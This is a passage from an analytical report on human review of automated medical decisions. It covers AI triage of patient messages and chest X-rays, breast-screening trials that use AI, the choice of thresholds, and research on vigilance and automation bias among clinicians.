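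Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, where the evidence points both ways, from novel ones, which differ from anything in the training data. Novel cases are more dangerous because a wrong answer can get a high confidence score. A typical classifier learns a boundary between two answers and gives low scores to cases near it, but a novel case may lie far from the boundary and so get a high score. Most such classifiers have no information about how common an input is, so they can't detect novelty. If the insurer's software was trained only on adults' files, it might refuse a child's scan with a confidence score of 99%.

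Engineers can add a separate filter that compares each new case with the training data, and refer a case to the nurse if either the filter or the confidence score flags it. The filter needs its own threshold, and it will also flag unusual cases that the software would have handled correctly.

The mix of cases can change too. When a new clinic joins the insurer's network, doctors start using a different form, or a sensor breaks, cases that were once rare can become common. The threshold stays at 0.90, but answers scored 0.90 may no longer be right 90% of the time. The insurer may be slow to notice, since it gets little feedback on cases that aren't referred to a person.

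### Medicaid patients' messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested referral on 2,000 text messages to care teams in Virginia, Washington and Ohio. The senders were patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians assessed each message without seeing any software's output and judged that 165 (8.2%) described a hazard, such as a child's overdose.

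The researchers tested 13 tools, from keyword rules to large language models, on the same messages. They also tried 217 ways of pooling the tools' answers and 156 two-stage combinations. They required software working without a clinician to reach at least 0.80 on both sensitivity and specificity, and no tool or combination did. The best balanced single tool had a sensitivity of 0.594 and a specificity of 0.592, and the best balanced combination had 0.685 and 0.575. Flagging messages by coin toss would give about 0.5 on both.

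Basu and colleagues also set a looser target for software that sends flagged messages to a clinician. The safer of the two workflows they proposed referred any message flagged by at least two of the 13 tools. It caught 155 of the 165 hazards, a sensitivity of 0.939, but sent clinicians 878 of every 1,000 messages. Picking 878 in every 1,000 at random would have caught about 88% of the hazards, so this workflow improved on chance by only about six percentage points.

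The 244 messages that no clinician would have read contained 10 hazards, a rate of 4.1%, which is about half the rate in the whole sample. Engineers had trained the care network's existing tool to treat a missed hazard as 25 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, leaving one of these messages unread is, on average, about as bad as a false alarm (25 × 0.041 ≈ 1.02), so having a clinician read all 244 would have been no worse than leaving them unread.

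The language models had no threshold to adjust, because in this set-up they returned a yes-or-no flag instead of a score. Given a prompt that stressed safety, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 30% of the hazards in real messages, GPT-5.5 caught 32% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 2%. On 41 messages that physicians wrote as test cases, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 81% of the hazards and GPT-5.5 caught 85%. Both caught every hazard in the test cases once the researchers supplied similar labelled messages as examples, but supplying examples for the real messages made both models worse. A care network that tested these two models only on the physician-written messages would have expected nearly every hazard to reach a clinician, but most would not have.

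The scores were also poorly calibrated. The researchers had corrected them using a separate set of 710 messages, but the corrected scores still didn't match the real rates in the test set. They attribute this to a difference between the two sets. However, both sets came from the same service over the same three years, so 710 messages may have been too few.

The results may not apply to all Medicaid patients, since this group visited emergency departments about four times as often as adults on Medicaid generally. The tools also had to judge each message alone and could not ask the patient questions.

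### Chest X-rays

Referral looks far more promising for chest X-rays. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that clears normal images by itself and leaves the rest to radiologists. On average, the software cleared 42.3% of images, with a pooled sensitivity of 97.8%. They conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice but rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

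The 42.3% is a poor guide to what a particular hospital can expect, because the studies' results ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. Vasilev and colleagues call the figure a weighted average, but it equals the plain mean of the 12 results in their table, so a sample of 810 images counts as much as one of 1.3 million. Weighting by the number of images would give about 77%, mostly because three studies supply 98% of the images.

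The share that software can clear depends on how many images are normal to begin with. Vasilev and colleagues applied the pooled sensitivity and a specificity of 94.8% to 10,000 patients at three different rates of abnormality, which gives these results:

| Abnormal images in the sample | Images cleared | Abnormal images among those cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9,461 | about 0 |
| 45% | 5,313 | 99 (1.9%) |
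| 85% | 1,609 | 187 (11.6%) |

With the same software, the share of images cleared drops from 95% to 16%. In the last row, more than one in nine of the images that no radiologist would read is abnormal, even though sensitivity is still 97.8%. Results in real hospitals may be worse than the table shows, because specificity was only about 70% in hospital samples, compared with almost 100% in general-population samples.

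A high clearance rate can also hide poor detection. In a study of more than a million images from India, the system cleared 99.8% of them but had the lowest sensitivity of all the studies, at 66.7%, missing 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal images. Abnormalities were so rare that only about one in a thousand of the cleared images was abnormal, and an organisation that looked only at that figure would think the system very safe.

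Vasilev and colleagues take their expected clearance rate for screening, 54.8%, from a Moscow study that Vasilev also led. The software in that study missed 290 of about 260,000 abnormal images and raised no false alarms on 315,201 normal ones. This result is remarkable for any classifier and needs independent confirmation. About 45% of the images were abnormal, whereas the review puts the usual rate for chest X-rays at 1% to 20%, so a typical screening programme might clear a larger share.

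Even allowing for these problems, the X-ray software did much better than the message tools, which would have left clinicians 88% of the work and still missed 6% of the hazards. One likely reason is that an X-ray contains most of the evidence a radiologist would use, while a short text message may leave out the symptom that matters. But only two of the 11 studies tested the software on images as they arrived. Most of the figures come from archived images, whereas breast-screening researchers have run trials with patients.

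## What breast screening shows about leaving cases to the machine

In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either sees something suspicious, a consensus meeting usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, note that screening in Norway finds no cancer in more than 99% of women. Radiologists therefore spend most of their time confirming that images are normal, and many programmes don't have enough radiologists.

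Screening is a better test of referral than health insurance, because many errors that go unnoticed at first are discovered later. An interval cancer is one that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram and others grew afterwards, so the interval cancer rate includes more than mistakes. But the rate should rise if a programme starts clearing more cancers as normal.

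Three large studies gave AI different roles in reading breast exams. In Sweden, AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read an exam. In Germany, it tagged exams as normal, but two radiologists still read each one. In Spain, researchers ran two strategies side by side, and under one of them no radiologist read the low-risk exams.

### One radiologist instead of two

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women. Half had standard reading by two radiologists without AI. For the other half, software scored each exam from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Exams scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and exams scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study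 shows*. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. This was a human-first arrangement because a person still decided every case, and the software controlled only whether a second radiologist read the exam.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
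| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates in the first row come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports a 44.2% reduction in reading workload. That reduction implies that nearly nine in ten exams had one reader instead of two.

AusDoc, Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) and *MASAI RCT* (2026), a release from the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, all reported that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. That figure comes from the ratio of the two groups' rates, 0.88, which has a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The data are therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. About 82 women in the AI group had interval cancers, compared with about 93 in the other group. If AI made no difference, chance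 would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten (p = 0.41).

MASAI tested only whether AI-supported reading was no worse than standard reading. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so they had to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The upper confidence limit was a rise of 18%, which just meets that standard. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, rightly calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant. AusDoc also reported 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes (43 cases against 59) and 21% fewer large tumours (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only descriptively.

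The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer (p = 0.031), but it comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, if they fell at all. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may save lives. The position paper treats the benefit as real because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, but some slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm could also fit that description.

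MASAI is good evidence that a screening programme can use one radiologist instead of two for most exams if that radiologist has the software's help, but it provides no direct evidence about using the software without a radiologist.

### What radiologists found behind the "normal" tag

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in Germany. Some of its authors work for Vara, the company that makes the AI software. When radiologists chose to use Vara's viewer, the software tagged the least suspicious exams as normal, and they could see the tag in their worklist before opening the exam. For the most suspicious exams, about 1.5% of the total, the software showed no assessment until the radiologist had finished. If she had judged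 the exam unsuspicious, an alert then marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

In this observational study, some radiologists read the tagged exams in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the harder ones, so the AI group ended up with easier exams. Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis plan and reweight the data. The detection rate in the AI group was about 8% higher before reweighting and 17.6% higher afterward (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), at 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 5.7. The correction is in the expected direction and several checks supported it, but more than half of the reported gain depends on it.

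Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive, accounts for 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000. The increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant.

The raw counts are more useful than the detection rates for judging human backup. In the AI group, radiologists read 154,891 exams that the software had tagged as normal. They recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. The table compares these figures with the results of the alerts.

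| | Radiologists reading exams tagged normal | Software alerting radiologists who had passed an exam |
|---|---|---|
| Exams read, or alerts shown | 154,891 | 2,233 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 204 |
| False recalls for each cancer found | 94 | 1.7 |

Radiologists found one cancer in about every 7,700 tagged exams they read. Two radiologists read each exam, and at the mean reading time of 39 seconds, each would spend about 84 hours reading for every cancer found. They also overrode 1,885 correct tags along with 20 wrong ones. Even before counting their time, the reading is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. Many people would accept that ratio, because a missed cancer can kill and only 82 of the 1,905 women recalled had a biopsy.

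The radiologists might have found more cancers if they had not seen the tag. They spent a median of 16 seconds on the four images of a tagged exam and 30 seconds on an exam with neither a tag nor an alert. Easy images take less time anyway, and the researchers could not time the control group, so the effect of the tag on reading speed is unknown. But the software also scored the control group's exams, and radiologists in that group found 25 cancers in the 107,164 exams it classed as normal, or about one in 4,300. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36 cancers in its tagged exams instead of 20.

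Radiologists who expect an image to be normal may well look less carefully, which is a form of automation bias. But the numbers are so small that chance could explain much of the gap. Radiologists may also have moved exams that worried them to their usual software, which would have put more of the cancers in the control group.

### The machine as backup to the radiologist

The alert reverses the usual arrangement, because the radiologist decides first and the machine issues an alert only if its result differs. Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That may be too strong, because an alert went to one reader and the other might have flagged the same exam. Bergan and colleagues cite Norwegian data in which one of the two readers had judged the exam normal for 23% of the cancers that screening found.

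Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts (52%). Nearly one in five of the alerts they accepted led to a cancer diagnosis. Only follow-up over two to three years can show how many rejections were right. If 2% of the rejected alerts had flagged a real cancer, radiologists would have dismissed about 23 cancers, more than they found by reading all 154,891 tagged exams.

Other studies have used software to check exams after two human readers. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, the software could send an exam to the consensus meeting after both radiologists had cleared it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than conventional reading. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that in the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, routine screening of 10,889 women found 106 cancers and AI helped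 to find another 11.

In GEMINI, where the AI was a backup, a coding error in an older IT system kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, from reaching it. Another 1,260 exams met exclusion criteria and were also left out. All these women still had ordinary screening, and radiologists found cancers at the same rate among those affected by the IT error as among the rest. If the AI had been the only reader of low-risk exams, the programme would have needed a safe default for every exam the AI failed to process, most sensibly sending it to a radiologist.

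### Exams that no radiologist reads

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams. They treated every tag as a final result, so the cancers and recalls from those exams were excluded from the AI group's figures. Cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls were 15.0% lower and the reading workload was 56.7% lower.

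The calculation assumes radiologists would have read the remaining exams exactly as they did. But those exams would have contained about 16 cancers per 1,000 instead of 6, and a radiologist who knows the easy cases are gone might look harder or recall more women. She would also lose the reassurance of seeing many normal images in between.

The Spanish trial, AITIC, used a paired design, applying both such a strategy and standard reading to the same women. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports on 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. Under the AI strategy, exams that the software rated low-risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every exam.

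The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, an increase of 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). Recalls rose by 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%), and the strategy failed the non-inferiority test for recall rate. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5% but wrongly says that the strategy passed this test.

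An exam that the software cleared could not lead to a recall, so leaving those exams unread did not cause the extra recalls. Every recall under the AI strategy came from the third or so of exams that radiologists read with AI support. Those radiologists recalled about 7 more women per 1,000 and found one more cancer, which is close to the ratio under standard reading (48 recalls for 6.3 cancers). Local rules may have added to the increase. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* explains that Córdoba's screening programme, which hosted the trial, calls a woman back for tests if either reader asks for it, with no consensus meeting. A programme with such a meeting might prevent some of these recalls.

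Neither AITIC nor MASAI measured interval cancers among women whose exams no person had read. AITIC used a paired design, which is efficient because each woman serves as her own comparison, and safe because two radiologists under the standard strategy could still find a cancer that the software had cleared. Any interval cancers that appear later will therefore have gone undetected under both strategies, so their overall rate can't show how many there would have been under the AI strategy alone. MASAI could compare interval cancers between its groups, but a radiologist read every exam in both.

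Standard reading would also have exposed a fault in the software quickly, because radiologists would have begun finding cancers in exams it had cleared. A programme without standard reading might learn of the fault only when interval cancers appeared, perhaps a year or two later. It could keep some of the protection by having radiologists read a random sample of cleared exams, but cancers are so rare among these that a small sample would reveal a serious failure and miss a modest decline.

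ScreenTrustCAD has a similar limitation because it was also a paired comparison, in which people read the same exams as the AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone was non-inferior to two radiologists at detecting cancer in that study, with a ratio of 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04).

### What it costs to move the threshold

The number of cancers in exams that no radiologist reads depends on where a programme sets the threshold. Bergan and colleagues studied 99,489 past exams from two Norwegian centres, each read by two radiologists. They used Transpara, ScreenPoint Medical's software, which scores exams from 1 to 10, and asked what would have happened if exams scoring 1 to 5, or 1 to 7, had never reached a radiologist. The last two rows and the last column of the table are calculated from their counts.

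| Scores that the software clears alone | Exams no person reads | Cancers cleared, of the 688 that screening found | Exams saved for each further cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 55.4% | 15 (2.2%) | 3,677 |
| 1 to 7 | 70.8% | 21 (3.1%) | 2,550 |
| 1 to 8 | 79.4% | 42 (6.1%) | 405 |
| 1 to 9 | 89.5% | 71 (10.3%) | 349 |

Raising the limit from 5 to 7 saves people from reading about 15,300 exams, but the machine clears six more exams with cancer. Going from 7 to 8 saves only 8,510 more readings and clears 21 more exams with cancer. A manager who looks only at the average could easily miss this change, because only about one in 1,900 exams scored 1 to 8 contains one of these cancers. The relevant figure for the decision about score 8 is the rate among the exams that step would add, which is one in 405.

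The last row uses the same cutoff as MASAI, which gave exams scored 1 to 9 to a single radiologist. In the Norwegian data, clearing those exams without any reader would have missed a tenth of the cancers that screening found. The single radiologist in MASAI therefore still had a substantial share of the cancers to find, whereas PRAIM's tagged exams accounted for only about 1% of the cancers that readers found in their group.

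AITIC used the same version of Transpara as the Norwegian study. The maker classes scores of 1 to 7 as low risk. If AITIC used that limit, and the same share of cancers scored low in Córdoba as in Norway, the software would have cleared about six of the roughly 197 cancers that standard reading found. The AI strategy found about 31 more cancers than standard reading, so AI-supported reading would have added far more cancers than were missed by leaving exams unread. But the added cancers would not be the same ones as those missed, and the women whose cancers the software cleared would be worse off.

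Radiologists miss cancers too. If one of the two readers misses the cancer in 23% of the cases that screening finds, an average reader misses between 11% and 12%. Software that clears exams with scores of 1 to 7 misses 3.1%. This comparison favors the software, because it keeps 29% of all exams for further reading at that threshold, and a radiologist who called that many suspicious would also miss fewer cancers.

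The scenarios also leave out interval cancers. The two radiologists found 21 cancers among women with scores of 1 to 7, but another 64 women with those scores had an interval cancer. A programme that kept radiologists on these exams would therefore have left most of the 85 cancers undetected until later, though some of the 64 were probably invisible on the mammogram.

Of the 195 interval cancers, which screening had not found, 87 had the highest score, 10. A machine backup might have helped in these cases, but an alert on every exam that scored 10 and that screening had called negative would have produced about 9,800 alerts for at most 87 cancers. PRAIM's much stricter threshold avoids most of those alerts.

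A threshold that works in one place may not work in another. In Stavanger, 94.8% of the cancers that screening found had a score of 10, compared with 85.6% in Bergen, though both centres used the same software and the same manufacturer's X-ray machines. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers who introduced an AI reader at 12 London sites changed its operating threshold partway through to make the AI reader more specific. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM. A programme that lets software clear exams would need to recheck its threshold after each update.

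### What women and regulators accept

*How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?* (Popic, Marinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports on 90-minute online discussions with 40 Australian women of screening age. The women first watched videos about AI, screening and the evidence available in 2022, then considered four arrangements: AI helping two radiologists, AI replacing one of them, AI reading the low-risk exams alone, and AI reading everything alone.

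The women consistently rejected having AI read every mammogram. Triage, in which the software alone reads low-risk exams, divided them more than any other option. Supporters thought human control could mean directing radiologists to the difficult images, and they liked the idea of a threshold that a screening programme could adjust. Opponents thought it meant a person deciding about every mammogram, and evidence of safety did not change their minds. Some women suggested that radiologists check a subset of the exams that AI had read alone.

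A study of 40 people can't show how common each view is, and these women had not seen the results of MASAI, PRAIM or AITIC. Better results might persuade the women who doubted the evidence, but probably not those who want a person to make the final decision whenever one is available. In GEMINI, only 93 of 17,421 women opted out. But that study kept human readers, so the low number is weak evidence that women would accept a result no person had checked.

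Regulatory approval of screening software covers a stated use, so approval to assist a radiologist does not by itself allow the software to issue a normal result without one. Vara's product has a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the EU, and Eisemann and colleagues describe its purpose as displaying mammograms and sorting exams to assist radiologists. Transpara also has a CE mark, as well as approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

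Eisemann and colleagues called for an assessment of the risks and legal implications, followed by guidance on when AI-supported reading may replace human double reading. Allegretto reports that in 2026 the AITIC researchers were still asking for studies of the legal and safety questions that arise when no radiologist reads the low-risk exams.

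## Whether the reviewer notices that the machine is wrong

The second premise of the argument for a human backup is that the reviewer will recognise the errors that reach her. Any she misses still take effect. Four things can stop her from recognising an error. Her attention may fade when she monitors for a long time. Errors may be so rare that she stops expecting them. She may check less because the machine has usually been right, which is called complacency. The machine's answer may also shift her own judgement towards it, which is called automation bias.

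Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A nurse may uphold the software's refusal even though the physiotherapist's letter is in the file (an error of commission), or miss a problem because the software didn't flag it (an error of omission). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that older automation, for example in aviation, has caused both kinds of error, and that the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

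### Long watches

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why its radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. Mackworth had people watch a moving clock hand for more than two hours and report its occasional irregular steps. People missed more of these steps as time went on, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people couldn't sustain their attention. A later review, *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, cites a 15% drop in detection within 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

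*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline in vigilance among Mackworth's observers. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, so reminding reviewers to be careful after a missed error probably won't help much.

These findings apply most directly to monitoring, where a person watches a stream of automatic decisions and rarely has to intervene. A nurse working through a queue has to act on every file, which may keep her more alert.

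### Ability and readiness to object

A reviewer may let an error through because she can't tell it from a right answer, or because she has doubts but not enough to object. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Each file gives her some evidence that the machine is wrong. Wrong outputs produce more evidence on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Her criterion is the amount of evidence she needs before she objects.

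Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain why a detection rate alone can't distinguish a change in a reviewer's sensitivity from a change in her criterion for objecting. The rate falls if her sensitivity drops or her criterion becomes stricter. Her false objections increase in the first case and decrease in the second, so they can be used to tell which one changed.

The reviewer in the earlier example recognised 70% of the 1,200 wrong decisions she saw and overturned 2% of the 19,600 right ones. If the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, her d′ is about 2.6. The table shows what happens if only her criterion changes. Her d′ and the other figures stay the same, including the 2,000 errors the machine would make alone.

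| Reviewer's readiness to object | Wrong decisions recognised | Right decisions overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readier than before | 90% | 9.7% (1,909) | 2,937 |
| As before | 70% | 2.0% (392) | 1,636 |
| More reluctant | 50% | 0.5% (97) | 1,557 |
| Very reluctant | 30% | 0.1% (19) | 1,695 |

The reviewer who recognises only half of the machine's errors leaves fewer errors in total than the one who recognises 70%, because she wrongly overturns so few correct decisions. But if each machine error that gets past review does five times the harm of a wrongly overturned decision, the original 70% is the best of the four. A reviewer with a low catch rate may therefore be responding sensibly to the relative harm of the two kinds of mistake.

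The earlier reviewer who caught only 30% of errors and overturned 2% of right decisions has a d′ of about 1.5 and leaves 2,068 errors. The very reluctant reviewer also catches 30% but leaves 1,695. Encouraging both to object more often would raise both catch rates, but the reviewer with the lower d′ would overturn many more right decisions than the other.

Researchers still disagree about why observers report fewer targets during a long watch. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers became more reluctant to report a target, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less able to detect one. Observers may also stop looking for a while, which reduces both correct reports and false alarms. In many experiments, false alarms are so rare that these explanations are hard to tell apart. An insurer whose nurses almost never overturn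 the system's decisions would have the same difficulty.

### When errors are rare

Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the 1960s in which people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and looked for rows where one disk was slightly larger. The share of such rows ranged from 2% to 36%. When these rows were more common, people detected a larger share of them and raised more false alarms, so they had become more willing to report seeing one.

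Radiologists seem to behave similarly. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*) used 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists shared the reading without knowing the proportion of cancers, and held consensus discussions as in ordinary screening. Six weeks later they read the same exams with AI support. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

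| | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women not recalled | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening, where cancer was rare | 61% | 98% | 2.4 |
| Study without AI, where half had cancer | 81% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Study with AI, same exams | 75% | 86% | 1.8 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and became readier to recall women. That fits the higher figure for cancers and the lower one for healthy women. But d′ fell by almost half, and a change in readiness alone would have left it unchanged. The original readers were different people who also knew about any symptoms and earlier biopsies, and the study radiologists couldn't compare the exams with previous images. The difference in prevalence probably explains only part of the gap.

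Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect the opposite shift when radiologists read a list that software has rated low-risk. In PRAIM, radiologists quickly read the exams tagged as normal and may have missed some cancers in them, which would fit that prediction.

The effect gives referral an advantage over having a person review everything. In the earlier example, 2% of all decisions were wrong, but 5.8% of the referred ones were. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2.6 knows these rates and wants to minimise total errors. Her best criterion catches about 58% of the errors in the referral queue, but only about 41% if she reviews every decision, because more of her objections would then be mistaken.

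### Why a better machine's errors are harder to catch

If the machine's error rate then halved from 2% to 1%, the best catch rate for a person who reviews everything would fall from 41% to 31%, even if she was as able as before. A doubt worth acting on when one decision in 50 was wrong is more likely to be mistaken when only one in 100 is. The better machine would still be worth having, because fewer errors would get past her, about 690 in 100,000 decisions instead of 1,170.

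The reviewer may also become less able to notice errors as the machine improves. If engineers fix the obvious mistakes first, the remaining ones will look more like right answers. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports that people have difficulty telling accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as systems become more advanced. It gives the example of a machine that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who manage 80%, and raises the question of how often those doctors could tell when the machine was wrong.

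Complacency can also keep a reviewer from noticing errors. A nurse who has found nothing wrong in 500 refusals has little reason to open every attachment in the next one. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who explained both complacency and automation bias by how people allocate limited attention. On this account, a busy reviewer reasonably spends her time where she expects to find errors, but she may then miss errors elsewhere.

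Frequent false alarms make reviewers take a machine's flags less seriously, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls disuse. Reducing false alarms should counter this, but it may also make reviewers less suspicious when the machine flags nothing.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

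| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap somewhat overstates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column. A wrong BI-RADS rating also doesn't always change whether a woman is recalled. Because 30% of the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists had more reason to be suspicious than they would with a good commercial product, whose rare errors they might follow even more readily.

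*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. For scans with these false marks, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the marks, but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. Nine readers are too few to establish that expertise fully protects against false marks, particularly given Dratsch and colleagues' results.

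People also follow wrong advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and others in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy regardless of the label. Replacing the machine with a junior colleague would therefore not remove the problem, although a colleague is less likely to repeat the same mistake across thousands of files.

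Research on language models has found similar results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

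About 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the whole difference between the groups came from the three cases with planted errors, it would be about 28 points on each. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports on a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

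In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, radiologists using AI support missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it. They also wrongly recalled fewer healthy women, 53 instead of 124. The software alone flagged 69% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women, so the radiologists had moved towards its balance of errors. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this kind of shift, which a screening programme might use deliberately, from trust that leads to more mistakes of all kinds. Since d′ rose from 1.3 to 1.8, the shift probably did more good than harm, though reading the same exams a second time may also have helped. The radiologists tended to abandon a correct suspicion when the signs of cancer were subtle, which is when a second judgement is most needed.

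Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's support from those of physicians who didn't. The researchers took this as strong evidence that physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's output, but they didn't test what physicians would do if the chatbot made a serious mistake.

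### Deciding before seeing the advice

In all of these experiments a person made the final judgement, as in a human-first arrangement. Requiring a person's decision therefore gives little protection against automation bias if that person sees the machine's answer before deciding. A nurse who must approve every refusal, and who sees "refuse" at the top of each file, is in much the same position as the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study.

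Asking a reviewer to record her own decision before she sees the software's is an example of what psychologists call cognitive forcing. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that such methods reduce over-reliance. The recorded decision also shows what she thought before the advice could influence her.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 dermatology questions alone. After each question, the physicians saw an answer with citations from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of these (35%) the physician gave up the right answer. In another 171 cases the physician was initially wrong and CORA was right, and in 61 of these (36%) the physician didn't adopt CORA's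 answer. These physicians therefore made more errors by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, so an intervention that made them more sceptical of all CORA's advice could have lowered their accuracy.

In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who judged the case first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). They were also faster, by 92 seconds a case when the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions. Among those who judged first, consulting the AI afterwards improved the score on these decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The trial included no deliberately wrong advice, so it measured the drawbacks of judging first under conditions where doing so could bring little benefit.

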